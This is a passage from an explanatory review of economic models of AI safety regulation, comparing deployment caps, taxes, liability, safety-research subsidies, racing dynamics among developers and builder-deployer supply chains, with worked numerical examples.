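The tax is better if b is larger than h. In the safety model, b is 1 and h is 0, which is why the tax did better than the cap when AI turned out to be worth 20 dollars more per unit than expected. If each additional unit instead did 2 dollars more harm than the one before, h would be 2 and the cap would be better by 200 dollars per developer, before counting any effect on research. The cap also looks better when b is small, because a slight error in the tax then causes a large error in deployment.

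Both cases could arise with AI. If criminals use chatbots to write fraudulent emails, twice as many users might cause about twice as much fraud, which favours a tax. But if most banks rely on one model to manage their investments, a single flaw could make them all sell at once. The risk might be small when a few banks use the model and rise sharply as more adopt it, which favours a cap.

If the surprise concerns harm that developers neither know about nor pay for, the choice between a cap and a tax doesn't matter in this way. The surprise gives developers no reason to change how much they deploy, so deployment is the same under either policy and equally far from the best level. To correct the error, a regulator must learn about the harm and change the policy.

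### When developers and regulators disagree about harm

Developers and the rest of society may also hold different beliefs about AI's harms, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) emphasize in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. They point to disagreement among the field's pioneers. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak openly about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown.

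The usual remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a company for the harm it causes others. If the company pays only when harm occurs, its decision depends on how much harm it expects. Suppose developers in the safety model must pay for all the harm from their systems but expect only a quarter of the actual amount. They will make the same decisions as developers who know the full harm and pay for a quarter of it. Research stays at 2.5 points and welfare at 1,637 dollars, the same as without the tax.

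A regulator who knew that developers expected only a quarter of the harm could charge them four times as much. But Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers' beliefs are private, so the regulator can only guess the right rate. Setting a tax based on the regulator's own estimate of the harm also requires knowing these beliefs, because the tax should cover only the harm that the developer ignores.

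A limit on deployment avoids part of this problem, because developers have to obey it whatever they believe. Suppose both developers in the safety model expect no harm. With the subsidy of 100 dollars, they deploy 80 units under a cap of 80 units and 85 under a tax of 15 dollars. Welfare is 2,378 dollars with the cap and 2,349 with the tax. The difference is modest here because even developers who know the true harm pay for only a quarter of it. Neither policy corrects the mistaken developers' research, which is 11.1 points instead of 13.3.

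Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage policy. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release its system to everyone or must test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release or withdraw the system. In their model, this policy achieves the social optimum even if the regulator does not know what the developer believes.

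The model has a single developer and two periods. A test may or may not produce useful information, and the probability depends on the number of users:

probability of learning = (users in the test ÷ users needed for certainty)^α

The exponent α is below 1, so the first users teach the developer more than later ones. For example, if α is 0.5 and a test needs a million users to be certain of producing an answer, a test with 10,000 users has a 10% chance of producing one, and a test with 250,000 has a 50% chance. Test users can also harm other people, so the largest test is not necessarily the best. An unregulated developer chooses badly because it ignores part of this harm and is too optimistic about the rest.

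Some developers already test in this way. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave limited access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about possible risks before a wider release. Financial regulators similarly use regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try products on a limited number of customers. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have followed. German and American regulators use controlled tests for self-driving cars.

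This two-stage policy is an output limit that changes as evidence arrives. Guerreiro and colleagues mention related work by Koh and Sanguanmoo, in which a regulator unsure how companies learn does best with a quantity limit that it adjusts over time. But the two-stage policy relies on being able to withdraw a system. A developer can close access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Some harms may also appear only after a test has ended. And the developer in the economic model doesn't choose how much safety research to do, so the result isn't a reason to drop a research subsidy.

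### Liability compared with restrictions in advance

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, is more favourable to financial penalties. He compares policies that charge for harm with restrictions that a government imposes before it knows whether a technology is harmful. He finds that liability, under which companies pay for damage after it happens, does better than restrictions in many scenarios.

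His model has two competing technologies, each of which may be harmful. Scientists choose which one to improve, and companies choose which one to adopt. People can discover the harm only by using a technology. The more of the economy uses it without harm, the more confident people become that it is safe. Suppose each technology starts with a 40% chance of being harmful and half of the economy adopts each one. If no harm appears in the first period, the chance for each falls to 25%.

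Gans finds that possible harm is a reason to divide research between the two technologies, so that an alternative is ready if one proves harmful, but that it can also be a reason to concentrate research on the leading technology. Suppose that one successful round of research gives a technology a value of 10 and two rounds give it a value of 20, while the harm, if it exists, is 15. A harmful technology isn't worth using after one round, but it is after two, because its value then exceeds the harm. More research on the leading technology can therefore be insurance against discovering that it is harmful, and a ban removes this option.

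The argument assumes that harm stays the same as the technology improves, but more powerful AI may be more dangerous. If harm rises in proportion to a technology's value, further research can't turn a harmful technology into one worth using. The research in this part of the model makes the technology more useful, so it corresponds to capability research. The model doesn't include a separate choice to do safety research, which would reduce the harm itself.

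Liability does well in this model because it makes scientists and companies consider harm that might occur as well as harm that has already appeared. They can then respond to new evidence, which a ban set in advance can't do. In the safety model, full liability would also save public money by cutting the research subsidy needed for the first-best outcome from 100 dollars per point to 40.

Gans reaches a different conclusion from Guerreiro and colleagues mainly because they make different assumptions about what people believe. In Gans's model, everyone starts with the same estimate of the risk, so a company that will have to pay for harm expects the same bill as the regulator does. In the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, the company may expect a much smaller bill than the regulator does. They also note in their introduction that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from the liabilities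 they cover, which would leave developers to pay for harm themselves.

Liability is better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as faulty advice that costs customers money. Developers can learn from experience how often these harms occur, and they can afford the damages. The case for limiting deployment in advance is stronger for a rare catastrophe, because developers have little experience to correct their optimism and might be unable to pay.

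## Does the answer change when developers race each other?

In the two-developer model, a developer gains nothing by being ahead of its rival. In a race, much of the reward goes to the developer that finishes first or has the best system, and a disaster at one developer may ruin all of them. Computing power used for safety research can't also be used to go faster, so safety research reduces a developer's chance of winning as well as costing money. Safer technology can also make developers less cautious, as good brakes can lead a driver to go faster. A subsidy might therefore speed up the race, while a speed limit on all developers might ease the pressure to cut corners.

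In some economic models of these races, developers choose how much safety research to do, while in others the amount is fixed. Models that fix the amount can show what more safety research would achieve, but not whether a subsidy would lead developers to do more of it.

### Cheaper computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so two equally good developers have a 50% chance each. Its safety level gives the odds that it avoids a disaster. In the main version, a disaster at any developer cancels the prize and costs all of them money. In an alternative version, only the winner can cause one. The formulas are:

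performance = B × (performance compute)^b

safety = A × (safety compute)^a ÷ performance^k

The exponents a and b set how quickly extra compute improves safety and performance. The exponent k sets how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system gets more powerful.

A general subsidy makes all compute cheaper, so developers buy more for both safety and performance. Suppose a and b are both ½, and a developer whose odds of avoiding a disaster are 3 to 1 quadruples both kinds of compute. Its performance doubles. If k is 0, its safety also doubles, and the odds improve to 6 to 1. If k is 1, the extra performance cancels the safety gain, and the odds stay at 3 to 1. If k is 2, the odds fall to 3 to 2, so the chance of avoiding a disaster drops from 75% to 60%. When developers are identical, cheaper compute reduces safety if k is greater than a/b and increases it if k is smaller.

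Nobody knows k for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which helpful and harmless chatbots improved at similar rates as the models grew. This is mildly encouraging for cheaper compute, but it provides little evidence about systems powerful enough to cause a disaster.

A government could also give cheap compute to only one developer. If the discount is large enough, the chance of a disaster falls almost to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller discount may raise the chance of a disaster, since it gives the favoured developer more compute to race with and leaves its rivals in contention. The result for very large discounts also depends on the prize having a fixed size, because a developer that gains from better performance even without a rival would keep pursuing it.

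If the government can afford only a modest discount on compute, it has to choose the recipient carefully. Jensen and colleagues consider a developer that gets twice as much performance as its rival from the same compute, and halve the price of compute for one of them. If performance makes safety much harder, it is better to give the discount to the stronger developer, which then pulls further ahead and can spend more on safety. Helping the weaker one would narrow the gap and intensify the race. If performance has little effect on safety and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to help the weaker one, because a wider gap would lead the weaker developer to cut corners on safety. At the highest values of k in their example, no subsidy is best.

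Subsidizing the more careful developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to catch up and the careful developer may be unable to make up for that. If the subsidy goes to the less careful developer instead, that developer faces less pressure, and the careful one sacrifices less safety to compete. Helping the careful developer is clearly better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival believes that safety is trivially easy to achieve.

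Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically for many sets of parameters, so the patterns have not been proven mathematically. In the model, developers choose how much to spend on safety, but their research does not spill over. One developer's spending benefits its rival by making a shared disaster less likely, but it does not make the rival's own systems safer.

### Subsidies with conditions

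A plain-language summary of the 2023 paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu pursued this idea in a follow-up, which *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* summarises. They compare three policies with a general compute subsidy:

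- a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research
- a subsidy on all spending for developers whose plans meet a certified safety level
- a penalty for developers whose plans fall short of that level

Roughly speaking, certification, penalties and a subsidy restricted to safety research all improve safety more than a general subsidy does. Certification and penalties can be considerably more effective than the restricted subsidy, and can cost less for the safety they achieve.

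The summary gives no figures, but we can put round numbers into the 2023 formulas to see why this might be so. Suppose two identical developers compete for a prize worth 100, and each loses 50 if there is a disaster. Let the exponents a and b be ½ and k be 1, and choose A so that each developer has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster when there is no policy. The chance that both avoid one is then 81%.

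| Policy | Chance of no disaster | Cost to the state per developer | Expected payoff per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0 | 20.9 |
| Half-price compute for any use | 81% | 10.1 | 20.9 |
| Half-price compute for safety only | 84% | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Half-price compute for any use, if the developer is 95% safe | 90% | 11.3 | 29.0 |
| Fine of 5 for a developer that is less than 95% safe | 90% | 0 | 29.0 |

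The general discount achieves nothing here. Both developers double their compute, neither gets ahead, and the extra performance cancels the extra safety.

With the discount on safety compute, developers buy 73% more of it, but they also buy 15% more compute for performance because they are now more likely to survive and collect the prize. If they had not bought the extra performance compute, the chance of avoiding a disaster would have risen to 85% instead of 84%, so the extra compute cancels about a quarter of the gain.

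Certification prevents this because a developer loses its discount if it lets performance get ahead of safety. A discount on safety compute alone could also bring the chance of avoiding a disaster to 90%, but it would have to cover 92% of the price. That would cost the state 24.6 per developer, more than twice as much as certification.

The fine costs the state nothing because both developers prefer to comply, and it leaves them both better off. Each would like both developers to be 95% safe, but without the fine, each could gain about 4.5 by cutting corners while the other complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement that benefits both. The same argument appears in the follow-up's summary as a reason developers might welcome penalties.

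Unlike a subsidy for developers with a good safety record, a certification scheme bases eligibility on how safe a developer will be after it receives the money. A careful developer that would use its discount to race harder doesn't qualify. But the auditor has to judge this from the developer's spending plans, and the example assumes that the auditor can tell a 95% chance of avoiding disaster from a 90% chance.

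### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of firms affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI causes a catastrophe but delays its arrival. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

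Beyond a critical number of firms, AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, yet they keep racing. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well, every firm loses 60 if it ends in catastrophe, and the two outcomes are equally likely. A single firm expects to gain 50 and lose 30, a net gain of 20. With two equally matched firms, each expects to gain 25 and lose 30, a net loss of 5. But a firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and may still suffer a catastrophe caused by its rival.

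Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, more resources may also make AGI safer, as UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda work, explains. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A general subsidy could therefore improve safety in an industry with two developers and worsen it in one with six, even with the same technology. Likewise, a limit on compute could be harmful if there are few developers, because it takes resources from safety as well as speed.

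Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A publicly funded project that puts safety before speed could also help, partly because private firms would respond by being more careful. A firm that credibly commits to moving more slowly can also lead its rivals to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that each of these measures improves welfare in some circumstances but not all.

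Developers are also more likely to hold back output when there are fewer of them. Firms in this model choose how much to spend on safety, but the abstract mentions no spillovers between them, and the extra resources are not reserved for safety. The result is therefore more relevant to general subsidies than to subsidies for safety research.

### How much of a safety gain does extra speed use up?

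*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends Gan's single-developer model of compute allocation to three competing labs. Each lab uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research, which makes only its own systems safer, and chooses how to divide the rest between capability research and serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stood to gain. If there is no catastrophe, the labs compete for a commercial prize, and arriving early improves a lab's odds. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, instead of one in three.

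Gan sets the strength of this competition so that the race matches the baseline he assumed in his earlier model, where 50% of compute goes to capability research, the takeoff period is 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

He then makes safety research more productive and compares what happens when the labs keep the same speed with what happens when they choose their speed again.

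| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe probability at the old speed | Catastrophe probability after labs respond | Compute share of capability research after labs respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 66% | 61% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 59% | 78% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 44% | 95% (the maximum) |

When safety research works better, less danger remains, so another month of delay removes less of it and a lab has less reason to wait. The resulting faster race offsets between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

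Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every lab has to use 10% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the labs raise capability research to 59% of their compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 67.5%. If they have to use 25% for safety, they put all the remaining compute into capability research and leave none for customers, and the probability is 53.6%.

Extra speed is sometimes justified. A common rule that sets one speed for all labs, in their joint interest, also allows faster progress when safety research is more productive. Similarly, in the two-developer model, a subsidy raises deployment, and society benefits if developers pay for all the harm they cause. The problem in Gan's race is that labs start out much too fast. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts total hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole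 period) by at least 8.3 percentage points, while the common rule requires a cut of only 0.25 points.

This gap arises because each lab hopes to take the prize from its rivals and because each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. As in the two-developer model, how much each cause explains depends on which we remove first. Competition for the prize explains 91% of the difference in catastrophe probability if we remove it first, and 39% if we remove it second.

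Under the common rule, the labs use 0.06% of their compute for capability research, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%. This rule doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting or the harm a catastrophe does to everyone else, so it isn't first-best. If the rule can delay progress by at most 12 months, the probability falls only to 47%. That is still a larger reduction than the labs achieve by using five times as much compute for safety while they race.

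Restraint by a single lab reduces the probability of catastrophe by only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If one lab slows to 0.06%, its two rivals reduce their share from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. Gan therefore expects little change in speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American technology companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but lets each company choose its own speed.

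In this model, if every lab publishes all its capability findings immediately, none can get ahead, and each lab's research adds to a danger that all of them share. The labs therefore slow down to the pace of the common rule without being told to. This contradicts the advice that developers should share safety methods and keep capability research secret. However, the result requires complete and immediate publication, because labs that keep some findings private still have a reason to race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, whom publication would help.

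The size of all these effects depends on how dangerous the race is. The common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe by 69 percentage points when that probability is 75% at full speed, but by only 21 points when it is 25%. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition in the model makes labs choose the 50% share that Gan assumes.

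### When developers slow down on their own

In September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies said they supported slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-maximizing firms would slow down without government intervention.

Two firms each choose at every moment how fast to advance their capability, from a pause to full speed, and can respond to what the other does. Safety advances separately, at a constant rate slower than the firms' full speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

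Suppose a firm at full speed raises its own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, safety advances at half of full speed, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both keep pace with safety, profits grow by 5%. So racing adds 5 percentage points of growth and exposes the firms to disaster. There are then three cases:

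- If the annual risk of disaster is below 5%, the firms race, because the extra growth is worth more to them than the danger.
- If the risk is between 5% and 10%, they may race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects the other to do.
- If the risk is above 10%, universal racing can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up 10 percentage points of growth in its own profit, and avoiding the risk is worth more than that.

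In the middle case, both firms prefer the slower pace, but neither can achieve it alone. They can maintain it if each expects the other to race forever once either breaks the agreement. This threat works only if firms discover violations quickly. A firm that can develop a system in secret for long enough builds a lead that its rival cannot overcome. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track companies' unreleased models.

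Faster safety progress makes cooperation easier in this model, whereas in Gan's model better safety research makes labs race harder. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two cutoffs fall from 5% to 2.5% and from 10% to 5%. At a risk of 4%, firms that could only race before can now agree to keep pace with safety, because they give up less growth by doing so.

Safety research encourages restraint when it makes a higher level of capability safe, but it can encourage racing when it only reduces the risk beyond the safe level. For example, if research halves that risk from 8% to 4% and leaves the safe level unchanged, the firms move from the middle case to the one in which they always race.

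Both firms benefit equally from safety progress, as they would from research with complete spillovers, but neither pays for it or chooses how much to do. The model is therefore a better fit for a public laboratory that publishes its results than for a tax credit for developers. It also shows why voluntary restraint may fall short of what society wants. The firms consider only their own profits, so they can accept a 4% annual risk of disaster that everyone else finds unacceptable.

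### Deploying too soon or waiting for a rival

Competition can also affect when developers release their systems. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with a system that may or may not be safe. Each firm can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later whether to release it. A firm that releases an unsafe system pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system in the next period. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market later.

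Suppose there is a 20% chance that both systems are unsafe and an 80% chance that both are safe. A safe system earns 50 in each period, and a firm that releases an unsafe one pays 250 in damages. A private test shows for certain whether a system is safe. If both firms wait, each expects to earn 40, because it has an 80% chance of releasing its system in the second period. If both release now, each expects to lose 10 in the first period and earn 40 in the second, for a total of 30.

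Waiting is better for the two firms together. But if a firm that releases alone earns 80 in the second period and leaves its rival 20, it can expect a total of 54, while its rival expects 16 from waiting and 30 from releasing now. So both release now and end up worse off than if both had waited. The incentive to release first is stronger when their systems are more similar, because being first is worth most when the rival's system is also safe and would otherwise take half of the market.

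The opposite problem can arise when private tests are unreliable. Releasing a system then reveals safety information that testing can't, and a rival with a similar system learns it without taking the risk. Each firm may therefore wait for the other to release first, even when both would gain from releasing early. This information spillover leads to too little experimentation.

Choi and colleagues find that firms tend to release too early when the chance of an unsafe system is low, and may release too late when it is moderate. When the chance is high, they wait, as they would if they coordinated. Better private testing can increase or reduce premature release, so a subsidy for testing could delay releases in one industry and speed them up in another.

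Liability can correct part of the problem, but full liability isn't always best. If a system earns its developer 100 and is worth another 50 to customers beyond what they pay, the developer ignores a third of the total benefit. The developer should pay for two thirds of the harm, so that it weighs benefits and harm in the right proportion. In the two-developer model, developers collect the full value of their AI, so they should pay for all the harm. Liability still leaves each firm eager to release before its rival. If a government can't reduce the advantage of being first, Choi and colleagues suggest direct regulation based on risk, such as the European Union's AI Act.

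The model has no safety research as such. Firms can learn whether a system is safe, but they can't make it safer.

### Subsidies and limits in a race

The models differ in the two features that matter most for a subsidy:

| Model | Do developers choose how much safety research to do? | Does it benefit rivals' systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Yes | The abstract mentions no spillover |
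| Gan | No, each lab uses a fixed share of compute | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh | No, safety advances at a fixed rate | Yes, completely |
| Choi and colleagues | No, developers only test and release systems | Information about danger does |

None of them is known to combine a race with safety research that developers choose and that spills over. We can add spillovers to the earlier example with a prize of 100. If half of each developer's safety compute also improves its rival's safety, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 81% to 83%, even though each developer buys slightly less safety compute. Halving the price of safety compute then raises that chance by about 3 percentage points, as it did without the spillover. A developer in this race cares about its rival's safety because both lose the prize if either has a disaster. In the two-developer model, a developer doesn't care about the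 other's safety, so spillovers cause a larger shortfall there.

The models give little support to general discounts on compute, which can improve safety, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how hard powerful systems are to make safe and how many developers there are. The case for subsidizing safety research still holds, because in both Gan's calibration and the example above, developers cancel only a quarter to a third of the gain by going faster. Racing does lower the return on public money, but attaching a safety condition to the subsidy can recover some of the loss.

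Racing strengthens the argument for limits that apply to every developer. Unregulated developers in a race go faster than is best even for themselves, so a common limit can make them all better off, whereas the cap in the two-developer model lowers the developers' profits. Restraint by one developer is less reliable. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals respond to a credible commitment by slowing down. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab can make its rivals speed up if the prize is modest compared with what they would lose in a catastrophe.

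The largest conflict between the models is over how a limit affects safety research. In the two-developer model, a cap reduces research because it leaves fewer units for research to protect. In Gan's model, labs always use 5% of their compute for safety research, so a speed limit gives that research more time. If labs could choose this share, they might reduce it when a slower race gave them less to protect each month. The limit would then achieve less. But a slower race would also reduce the pressure to move compute from safety to speed. A regulator could avoid depending on either response by combining a speed limit with a required level of safety research or a subsidy for it, for the same reason that the two-developer model needs two instruments.

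## What if one company builds the model and others deploy it?

The developers in the models so far both build and deploy AI systems, but many systems reach users through a second company. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, give the example of Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which adapt OpenAI's models with their own legal data and sell the result as assistants for lawyers. Here OpenAI is the builder, and the other two are deployers. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than the builder, but they adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs.

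If the builder makes its model safer, every deployer's product becomes safer too. This is a vertical spillover, because it passes from a supplier to its customers. Deployers pay for access to the model, so the builder can recover part of the value of its safety work through its fees, whereas it earns nothing from a rival that copies a published method. Economists have long doubted that such fees are enough. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, studied technologies that many industries build on. They concluded that the supplier and its users will both innovate "too little, too late" if they deal only through ordinary market transactions.

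### What the builder earns from safety work

Tsoy models one builder and several competing deployers, who act in this order:

1. The builder decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. It bargains with each deployer separately over an access fee.
3. Each deployer decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The deployers choose how much to produce.

In the last step, the deployers compete as in the standard model named after the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. Each chooses a quantity, and prices fall as the total rises. Using the AI model makes production cheaper but also causes accidents. A travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, for example, and the agency would then lose customers or pay a fine. These costs grow with use and shrink with safety data:

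cost per unit = unavoidable cost + avoidable accident cost ÷ (safety data)^s

The exponent s sets how quickly data reduces accidents. Tsoy took this form from research on how AI models improve with more training data.

Suppose, for example, that there are eight travel agencies, s is 1, and each unit of data costs 1 whoever collects it. The builder's data is less relevant to travel, so its value to each agency is only the square root of its quantity. Sixteen units of it are worth as much to an agency as 4 units of the agency's own data. The model starts with one unit, and each agency wants the equivalent of 10.

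If the builder adds 3 units, it has 4, which count as 2, and each agency adds another 8. If the builder added 12 more, each agency could add 2 fewer, saving the eight agencies 16 in total. But if the two sides have equal bargaining power, the builder can charge for only half of this saving. It would spend 12 to earn 8, so it stops at 3 units, even though the companies together would gain 4 from the extra 12 units.

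As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for this work, but each one bargains alone, after the builder has already spent the money, and pays for only part of its own saving. Tsoy finds that competition between builders would reduce the fees but not change how much safety work anyone does, as long as deployers can't switch easily.

In this example, the builder's underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the final products less safe, because the agencies do the remaining safety work themselves. The underinvestment would make the products less safe if the agencies left all safety work to the builder, which can happen in Tsoy's model when there are many deployers.

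The builder also earns nothing from preventing harm that deployers don't pay for. If deployers pay for a quarter of the harm and the builder can charge them half of what they save, the builder earns about 12.5 cents for each dollar of harm it prevents.

### Competition between deployers

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. Suppose an extra sale by one agency lowers a rival's price half as much as an extra sale by that rival would. Then, when one of the eight agencies cuts its accident costs, the other seven together lose 70 cents for every dollar it gains. Each agency therefore collects 10 units of safety data, although about 5.5 each would maximise the industry's total profit.

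Tsoy finds that deployers generally invest more in safety than is best for the industry's profit. With strong enough competition, they also invest more than is best for profits and consumer benefits combined, although the difference in this example is tiny (10 units compared with 9.9). More competition does not always make products safer, because with more deployers in the market, each sells less and has less reason to pay for safety.

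The comparison also leaves out harm that companies don't pay for, which Tsoy adds in an extension. If the agencies pay for only a quarter of the harm that training can prevent, the best level rises to about 19 units, far above the agencies' 10. But if training can't prevent most of the harm, the best level may fall, because safer models get used more, which causes more of the remaining harm.

### Audits, minimum standards, fines and subsidies

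Tsoy compares four ways to increase safety work. The table applies them to the travel agencies.

| Policy | Builder's added data | Each agency's data | Final safety level | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 10 | Companies |
| Audit that requires 15 units from the builder | 15 | 6 | 10 | Builder loses 4, agencies gain 8 |
| Minimum level of 12 for the agencies' products | 3 | 10 | 12 | Agencies and builder |
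| Accident costs 44% higher because of fines | 3 | 10 | 12 | Agencies and builder |
| 31% subsidy for the agencies' data | 0.9 | 10.6 | 12 | State pays 26 |
| 50% subsidy for the builder's data | 15 | 6 | 10 | State pays 7.5 |

The minimum standard and the fines make the model less valuable to the agencies, which then pay the builder lower fees, so the builder shares the cost.

Auditing the builder or subsidising its data moves safety work to the builder, where it is cheaper, but leaves the final products as safe as before. The builder would have to do far more safety work before the agencies had none left to add, which in this example takes a subsidy of more than 80%.

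A subsidy for the agencies makes their products safer, but it reduces the builder's work from 3 units to about 1. The builder earns money by saving the agencies the cost of collecting data, and this saving is worth less when the state pays part of that cost.

Because fines reduce profits and subsidies raise them, the policies also affect how many companies use AI. Deployers may stop using the model if the minimum standard is too strict, and the builder may leave the market if its audit is too strict. Tsoy suggests that the government could recover part of a subsidy's cost by taxing the companies that benefit. All these results assume perfect enforcement.

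Subsidising deployers' computing power is a less certain way to help their customers. Beijing has committed 100 million yuan a year to such subsidies for companies working on large AI models. Qian and colleagues model a builder that rents computing power to two competing deployers so they can adapt its AI model. They find a subsidy benefits consumers only when computing power or data preparation is already fairly cheap. Their analysis is about product quality in general, not safety.

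Older research on minimum quality standards gives another reason for caution. Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000) found that a mild standard reduces total welfare when firms compete on quantity, as they do in Tsoy's model. *A dynamic perspective on minimum quality standards under Cournot competition* (2011) explains that such a standard reduces profits and prices some customers out of the market, and that these losses outweigh the gains to customers who value quality most. When firms compete on price, a moderate standard usually increases welfare. But Valletti's result does not count harm to outsiders, which is the main reason for a safety standard and can reverse the result if it is large enough.

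Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. A deployer has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would bankrupt it, so the builder would probably earn even less from preventing such disasters.

### Does it matter who is liable?

Tsoy assumes that only deployers pay for accidents, but the law is moving away from this. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which applies even without negligence, to companies that make defective components and software.

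Tsoy finds that dividing the same liability between the builder and the deployers changes only the fees. The builder charges more to cover its share, and everyone's profits and safety work stay the same. By contrast, the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies, suggests that making builders liable would help, because a party that could reduce harm but bears none of it invests too little.

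This assumes that the builder can negotiate both the fee and the deployer's safety work. A builder that sells access to thousands of small customers on standard terms can't easily do that, so Shavell's argument may describe its situation better. In Tsoy's model, liability that adds to the total bill can also increase safety work if training can prevent most of the harm.

### How a weak safety standard can backfire

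A minimum safety standard that applies only to deployers can make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this in a model with one builder and one deployer. The two companies first agree on how to split the revenue. The builder then does some safety work, and the deployer adds more. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and each company's cost rises with the square of the safety work it does.

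The main example is easier to follow with its numbers multiplied by 100. Each point of safety then brings in a dollar, which the companies split equally. Doing 10 points of work costs a company 1 dollar, and doing 50 points costs it 25 dollars.

| Minimum standard | Builder's work | Deployer's work | Final safety | Builder's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 50 | 18.75 | 18.75 |
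| 49 for the deployer | 0 | 49 | 49 | 24.50 | 0.49 |
| 50 for the builder | 50 | 25 | 75 | 12.50 | 31.25 |
| 50 for the builder and 100 for the deployer | 50 | 50 | 100 | 25.00 | 25.00 |

Without a standard, each company does 25 points of work, because the next point would cost more than the 50 cents it would earn. If the builder did nothing, final safety would be only 25, and the builder would lose revenue.

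With a standard of 49, however, the builder can do nothing and still count on a final level of 49, because the deployer must reach that level to sell anything. The builder gives up 50 cents of revenue but saves 6.25 dollars. The deployer does all the work and is left with almost no profit.

Safety falls by only one point here, but with the same equal split, a standard of 38 also leads the builder to stop work and lowers final safety from 50 to 38. If the standard is below 37.5, the builder does better by continuing as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard lowers safety in this way whenever both companies get part of the revenue. They also find the effect in simulations where the companies choose performance as well as safety.

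Standards for both companies can make the product safer and increase both profits. A point of safety earns the two companies a dollar between them, but the one that does the work gets only 50 cents, so each does too little safety work. They could promise each other to do more, but the deployer moves last and would gain by breaking its promise once the builder had done its share. A legal standard makes the promise binding, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

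A strict standard for the deployer alone can reach the same level of safety. If the standard is 100, the builder does 29 points of work and the deployer does 71. But the deployer then makes no profit, so any stricter standard would require more work from the builder or drive the deployer out.

### Why the two models disagree

In Tsoy's model, a weak standard for deployers has no effect. The travel agencies would reach a safety level of 10 even if the builder added nothing, so a standard of 9 gives the builder no new opportunity to leave work to them.

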